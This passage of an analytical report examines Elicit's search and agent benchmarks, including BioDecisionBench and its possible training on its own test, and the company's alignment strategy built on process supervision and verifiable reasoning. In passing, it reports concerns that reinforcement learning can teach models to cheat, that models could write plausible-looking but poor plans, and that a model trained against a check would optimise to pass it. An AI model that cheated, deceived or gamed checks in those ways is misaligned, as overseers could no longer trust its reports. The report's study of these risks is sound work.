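Elicit also tested its search on BioASQ, a collection of questions written by biomedical experts outside Elicit, who chose a set of papers sufficient to answer each one. For "Are astronauts in higher risk for developing cancer?", they chose two papers. *Comparing Elicit to Web Search APIs* (Prasad, August 2026) compared Elicit with four web search services on 5,486 questions. Elicit's first 50 results contained 60.3% of the experts' papers on average, against 40.3% for the next system, Exa. Elicit chose the benchmark, the competing services and their settings.

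Exa was also the only rival in that comparison at 50 results, because the other three services returned too few papers to score. At 10 results, Perplexity also qualified, and Elicit led it by 39.1% to 35.7%. A keyword search of OpenAlex, a free index of research papers, had been a stronger rival in an earlier test in July, when Elicit compared academic search engines on the same questions. It reached 47.4% at 50 results. A language model wrote one keyword query for each question, and a trained librarian might have done better. Elicit published its code and its own results, which makes its score easier to check.

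Even with 200 results, Elicit found only 70.8% of the BioASQ papers, compared with the 95% it reported for Cochrane reviews. Both figures could be right, because recall depends on the questions and reference papers used, and these differed between the two tests.

In an outside test of answers rather than search results, *AstaBench*, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, ranked Elicit among the three best tools for answering scientific questions. All three scored about 85% or higher, and one of the other two was the institute's own.

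Elicit built its own benchmark for the Research Agent. *BioDecisionBench*, from August 2026, has 40 tasks based on 26 cases of poor reasoning in the life sciences. One task concerns studies that suggested cancer patients live longer if they receive immunotherapy earlier in the day. The agent has to advise on whether to change patients' schedules or pay for a trial. Its score depends on how many of 31 known risks and weaknesses it identifies, such as that the effect disappeared when the cut-off for "early" was moved by half an hour.

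| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Elicit Research Agent | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.3% |
| Three specialised science agents | 45.6% to 48.6% |

Elicit chose the cases, the competing systems and the three AI models that marked the answers, and it wrote the marking criteria with help from people in the pharmaceutical industry. Its lead also depends on an extra step, in which another model criticises the agent's draft using guidance on common reasoning errors and the agent rewrites it. Without this step, Elicit did not beat the other systems in preliminary tests. This result is decent evidence that a separate check improves an answer, as the team's earlier work on Factored Verification had suggested, but weaker evidence that the program-writing design helps. A customer could try the same kind of critique with Claude or GPT.

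In its product log, Elicit describes the agent's models as "trained on BioDecisionBench", which raises further doubt about the agent's lead. The phrase may just be a loose way of saying that Elicit used lessons from the benchmark to improve the agent. But if Elicit tuned the agent on the same 40 tasks, some of the lead comes from that tuning. Elicit said in August that it would publish the benchmark soon. Others could then run the tasks, but they still wouldn't know how Elicit had used them.

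### Visible errors and missing papers

A careful user could catch many of the errors in these tests. Three of the four incorrect extractions in the Copenhagen test included numbers that aren't in the article, so anyone who looked for them there would notice. Lau and Golder could see why Elicit had rejected 11 of the vaping reviews, because its spreadsheet listed every paper it had screened and how each one did on every criterion. The spreadsheet also included the nine papers from before 2015. Users can overrule any of these screening decisions.

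Supporting quotations, recorded reasons for exclusion and consistent treatment of documents do not help with papers that the search never retrieved, such as the 31 vaping reviews missing from the spreadsheet. Elicit's report looks just as complete without them. Lau and Golder knew about the gap because they had a finished review to compare with, which someone who uses Elicit to avoid doing a conventional review will not have.

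Stuhlmüller raised a version of this problem on the June podcast. A model can show that some paper refutes a finding by producing the paper. There is no similarly short way to show that no such paper exists, so the user has to judge whether the search would have found one. With a recorded keyword search, the user can at least judge the search terms and repeat the search. Users can also check whether it returns papers they already know are relevant. If it misses several, the search needs work, but even a search that finds them all may have missed papers they don't know about.

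## What the company has said and done about alignment since 2023

Since separating from Ought, Elicit has pursued two aims, which it often treats as one in its statements. It wants to make AI systems safer by building them from steps people can check, and to help people reason well, especially about what to do as AI becomes more powerful. Ought's 2022 plan, *Elicit*, called the two "fundamentally intertwined", because the tool that improved people's reasoning would also demonstrate a safer design.

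Since 2023 Elicit has talked less about building safer AI systems and more about helping people reason better. A tool could serve one of these aims without the other. A black-box model that gave excellent policy advice would help people reason without showing anyone how to build safe AI. A fully transparent tool for drug companies might be a safer design, but it wouldn't help a government decide how to regulate AI.

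### Statements from 2023 to 2025

In a post on AI safety in October 2023, weeks after it separated from Ought, Elicit promised to improve "epistemics", meaning how people weigh evidence and form beliefs, which would help alignment researchers and people working on AI policy. It also promised to pioneer process supervision by showing others how it works in practice. Users would learn that they could demand transparency, companies would learn how to provide it, and the labs that train large models would support them. Elicit bet that such demonstrations, together with regulation and self-regulation, would lead to "a future where process-based systems dominate".

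In its mission statement from the same month, Elicit said its work was urgent because society will most need good decisions while machines are taking over much of its thinking. The company wanted governments, for example, to use rigorous analysis to decide their spending on pandemics and AI risk.

Elicit added an economic argument for alignment in February 2024. An "alignment tax" is the performance, money or time that a developer gives up to make a system safer. An "alignment windfall" is an investment that helps with alignment and also improves a company's finances within 3 to 12 months. Elicit offered itself as the best example, since its customers stake their reputations on being right and will pay for work they can check. The argument restated, in business terms, Brady's 2022 hope that others would copy Elicit out of self-interest. The company still planned to keep its component models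 small and their tasks narrow enough to supervise.

By January 2025, the big laboratories were using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher scores, to help produce models that reason at length before they answer, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 and DeepSeek's R1. Elicit's *Against RL* called the method "at best an intermediate step" towards safe superintelligence, and at worst an unsafe dead end. The method learns little from each example. It also tends to make a model's reasoning harder to read, as when an early version of R1 mixed languages. Most seriously, it can teach a model to cheat, as the founders had warned in 2022.

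The post illustrates the alternative with a new Elicit feature that few people use. A person would ask whether customers had never wanted it, or whether it ran more slowly in production than in tests. If customers had liked a prototype, the person would also know to avoid certain conclusions. Elicit wanted AI training to work like this investigation, which it called "System 2 learning" after psychology's term for slow, deliberate thought, but it had no method for doing this. One suggestion was to keep the language model fixed and let the larger system around it learn.

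*Against RL* attacks the laboratories' methods more sharply than anything in the 2023 posts, but it is less hopeful, because Elicit now expected reinforcement learning to succeed for some time before it failed. Four weeks later, Elicit announced its second funding round without mentioning alignment. It gave the arrival of powerful AI as its reason for expanding beyond academia. It argued that AI could reshape the world economy as early as 2027 and that institutions lacked the tools to cope.

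Stuhlmüller's talk that October, published by Elicit as *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?* (2025), was almost entirely about human reasoning. He thought that once AI could do AI research, people might have only 6 to 12 months before superintelligence, and he wanted tools for better judgement to be working by then. His examples included AI-written context notes for social media posts and tests of whether ChatGPT favours OpenAI.

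He also demonstrated an unfinished version of Elicit on the question of what would happen if California tried to secede. The software prompted the user to specify which sources and outcomes mattered, then produced a table of scenarios with probabilities. A user could trace each entry to a quotation and look up the plan that had generated the table. He acknowledged that most people used Elicit for more traditional questions in biomedicine or pharma, such as the burden of disease from antimicrobial resistance.

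### The April 2026 strategy

Elicit's *What's going on in AI?* (2026), an excerpt from an update to investors, is the company's fullest account of how selling to drug companies could help with AI risk. Elicit told investors that by about 2030, AI laboratories might rather lose all their human researchers than all their AIs. It listed misaligned AI, extreme inequality, AI-supported authoritarianism and new biological weapons among the dangers. Society could slow AI development to gain time or use early AI systems to prepare faster, and Elicit's work takes the second approach.

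Models improve fastest where results are easy to check. A program either passes its tests or doesn't, and a security researcher can confirm that a software flaw is real. Hard-to-verify tasks, such as long-term planning, have no comparable check. Elicit therefore wants to make such tasks easy to verify. Suppose a drug company wants to know how large a burden a disease places on society. Nobody can look up the right answer, but a checker can see whether the model read every study it was supposed to, whether each figure appears in its source, and whether any of the estimates contradict each other.

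The update lists process supervision as one of seven techniques for doing this, along with splitting up tasks, checking where claims come from and writing out probabilities. In 2023 the company promised two contributions to AI safety, and process supervision was one of them.

Elicit chose health economics as the first field in which to show that the strategy works. Health economists at drug companies estimate whether a medicine is worth its price, using trials, patient records, insurance claims and indirect comparisons with rival treatments. The work is valuable and hard to check, and it combines science, economics and regulation, as many questions about AI policy do. Elicit said it could not start with problems that lacked good revenue potential, and that hard-to-verify work is harder to sell because organisations like to buy things with measurable payoffs.

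Elicit admitted that health economics was an imperfect fit. The field is "significantly about persuasion", since a drug maker has to convince the authorities that its product is worthwhile. It is not the most central field for managing AI, apart from helping with biological threats created using AI. Its decisions also rest on clinical and insurance data, which makes them easier than the hardest ones about geopolitics or alignment.

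Elicit's answer to the problem of persuasion was to help regulators too, so that both sides would compete on the quality of their reasoning. That could work, but until regulators use the tool, it strengthens only the sellers. Health economics also has a wealth of data, so success there would not show whether the same methods work when data is scarce, as it often is for the AI decisions Elicit cares about most.

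After health economics, Elicit planned to expand its sales and evaluation teams into policy, government and other industries earlier than a company normally would. It wanted to be "in the relevant rooms" at national and international agencies and at AI companies, and thought automation could not shorten the time needed to build those relationships. It planned to automate as much of its other work as possible, so that it could act as if it had 10 or 100 times as many staff. The published excerpt gives no date for the first government customer, although the company's forecast left it only about four years.

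### Are models still weak at hard-to-verify tasks?

The strategy assumes that better models alone will not solve the problem. Elicit told investors that it expected the next generation of models to be somewhat better at hard-to-verify work, but not radically better. In June, Stuhlmüller told The Cognitive Revolution that a model might put the chance that a clinical trial fails at 30%, then change its estimate after almost any objection, including ones that an expert would already have considered. He also found models "surprisingly useless" for planning company strategy, even with access to his email and internal messages. These are one user's impressions, and his company sells a product meant to address the problem.

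Later results suggest that he was too cautious about at least some of this work. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent managed 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Most freelance projects have no automatic test of quality, so this large rise in about a year is evidence against the idea that models improve quickly only where software can check the answer.

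But a client can usually judge a finished design by looking at it, which nobody can do with a ten-year forecast or a policy on AI. The index is therefore little guide to the decisions Elicit has in mind. BioDecisionBench is closer to those decisions, and Elicit's agent did best on it, but Elicit wrote the test. Elicit's assumption still looks reasonable for decisions whose results are slow to appear, though it applies to less of the economy than it did in April.

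### Process supervision in mid-2026

Elicit's *Planning is unsolved*, from May 2026, distinguished between models that plan well for themselves and models that help people plan. Training on longer tasks will improve the first kind but may not give people better plans. Models may also soon write plans that look good whether or not they are, so Elicit wanted tools that check how a model arrived at its plan and whether it considered all the evidence.

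This is close to the alignment problem, but Elicit presented it as a problem for its customers. The post's examples are mostly drug trials, product launches and Elicit's own features, and it ends by offering early access to the top 20 drug companies. It doesn't discuss risks from AI.

On the June podcast, Stuhlmüller joked that the team had been "young and naive" to emphasise checking the process so heavily. He thought the reasons for doing so had largely held up, but that it was still unclear how much to check the process and how much to check the output. He said that all the leading models learn from outcomes, and that Elicit was among those trying to patch the resulting problems in the layer above the models. In 2023 the company said it preferred systems made of small, transparent parts to large black-box models. It now runs its checkable plans on models trained in the way that *Against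 RL* criticised.

Two research ideas from the interview continue the earlier work. Stuhlmüller wanted AI systems to produce "certificates" of good reasoning, which would let someone check an answer without watching the process, as a formal proof does in mathematics. Outside mathematics, a certificate might show how the conclusion would change if the inputs did. Byun said the team had learned from Ought's work on ICE that reading every step is an inefficient way to find mistakes, and that independent checks of this kind scale better.

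The other idea is a "world model", a record of what is known about a subject, kept outside the language model in text files, graphs or tables. A person could inspect it, and the system would update it as new papers came in. This would be one way for a system to learn while its language model stays fixed, as *Against RL* had suggested. Stuhlmüller described it as ongoing research.

He also described a limit to the April strategy. A check for contradictions can reveal mistakes in a model that has already been trained, but if a developer trained a model to pass that check, the model would optimise hard against it, and spot checks would no longer be enough. He thought it would be much harder to reduce a task like company strategy entirely to parts that a machine could verify. Elicit was not trying to train a large model of its own, so its current methods help people use existing models more safely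 but do much less to show laboratories how to train safer ones.

### Customers, research and hiring

In April 2026, Elicit reported company-wide agreements with about 30% of the top 20 drug companies, or roughly six. By June the podcast's host put the number at seven. Byun said that Elicit's life sciences business was most concentrated in early-stage research, with customers such as discovery biologists, so health economics was not yet its centre. He said that academics and other individuals were Elicit's largest group of users overall. The industries menu on Elicit's website lists pharma, academia, medical technology and consumer goods, but not government or policy.

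The best evidence of use in AI policy and safety dates from before the separation. By 2022, researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University, had cited Elicit in three publications. At least 8% of users then had explicit ties to the rationality or effective altruism communities, where concern about AI risk is common. In its main statements since 2023, the company gives no newer figure and names no government agency as a customer. In its February 2025 funding announcement, it names VDI/VDE, a consultancy with government clients, but doesn't say what subjects the consultancy used Elicit for. The absence of agencies is weak evidence that none use Elicit, since they may prefer not to appear in a company's publicity.

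Elicit has published little alignment research since Factored Verification in October 2023. Since then, it has blogged the essay *Against RL*, comparisons of models and search engines, and BioDecisionBench, a benchmark relevant to human reasoning, but only in the life sciences. Far more of its posts are about products and drug development. No post's title or summary up to November 2026 suggests an experiment on whether checking steps would catch a deceptive model. Ought's experiments had not tested this either. Elicit may have done work that it has not posted on its blog.

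Elicit was looking for product managers and software engineers in September 2023, and in January 2025 it advertised a research residency for people who wanted to build a "System 2 learner". By April 2026 its hiring priorities were sales and evaluation. These statements don't show how many people work on alignment. The company's plan to automate itself had progressed furthest in software engineering, where by June a system was completing 30 to 50 changes a week without human help.

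There is also little sign that AI labs have adopted Elicit's methods. In June, Stuhlmüller guessed that the labs grade final outputs against detailed criteria but do little to evaluate the process, though he stressed that he was speculating. He didn't suggest that Anthropic had copied Elicit with its similar workflows feature.

Some alignment researchers are also making hard problems measurable. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, written during a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems look for training methods that improve scores on tests for failures such as deception and flattery. The strongest methods significantly reduced the failures they targeted. This resembles Elicit's strategy, but it uses the tests as training targets, and Stuhlmüller expected partial checks to fail when used that way.

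### Does revenue set the agenda?

Critics can point to Elicit's own statement that it cannot start with problems that lack revenue potential. They can also question the value of its first product. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) doesn't name Elicit, but it gives automating highly structured literature reviews, such as those that combine randomised medical trials, as an example of insufficient ambition. Someone could automate such reviews perfectly without speeding up strategic thinking very much. Forethought also advised against building things that larger companies have strong reasons to build anyway.

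Forethought otherwise shares much of Elicit's outlook. The post gives a personal estimate that the risk of an AI takeover would more than halve if people had reasonable beliefs about it, and it recommends getting AI companies and governments to use such tools early. It also calls for experiments on which arguments, and which ways of splitting them up, help people reach the truth in areas that are hard to verify. Ought ran an experiment of this kind with its film reviews, so the work Forethought wanted was closer to Ought's research than to Elicit's main product.

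In its April update, Elicit responded to the worry about revenue by saying that the problems it solves first must resemble the ones it ultimately cares about, and that it will need to work in several fields because no single one is best in every respect. Stuhlmüller added on the podcast that a company that merely improved its user numbers would probably fail at its mission. These answers are sensible, but almost any profitable field that involves difficult judgement could count as a step towards AI policy. Government customers would be better evidence that the plan is working.

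### Does Elicit speed up AI development?

The other objection is that better research tools also help people who make AI more capable. When Elicit became a company in September 2023, it named OpenAI among the organisations whose researchers used the product. It didn't say what they used it for, which could have included safety work. In June 2026, Stuhlmüller described uploading one of his old machine-learning papers and having Elicit redo some of the experiments in about ten minutes, so the product can do some AI research directly.

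Ought replied in 2022 that such a tool would also help safety research. It also argued that Elicit would contribute little to AI development compared with products built for that purpose. That argument is stronger now that laboratories have their own powerful coding agents. But safety researchers can use those agents too, so Elicit also contributes less to their work. Lorenzo Buonanno asked in Ought's 2022 question-and-answer session whether it might be better to slow research down, and the thread showed no reply.

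The reader who first raised the worry, in response to Ought's theory of change, also doubted that better planning would make powerful organisations more careful. The reader wrote that important actors rarely do enough about large risks, even ones they can predict reasonably well, such as pandemics. Ought answered that it would study Elicit's effects and change its plans if the downsides outweighed the benefits, but Elicit's blog lists no such study.
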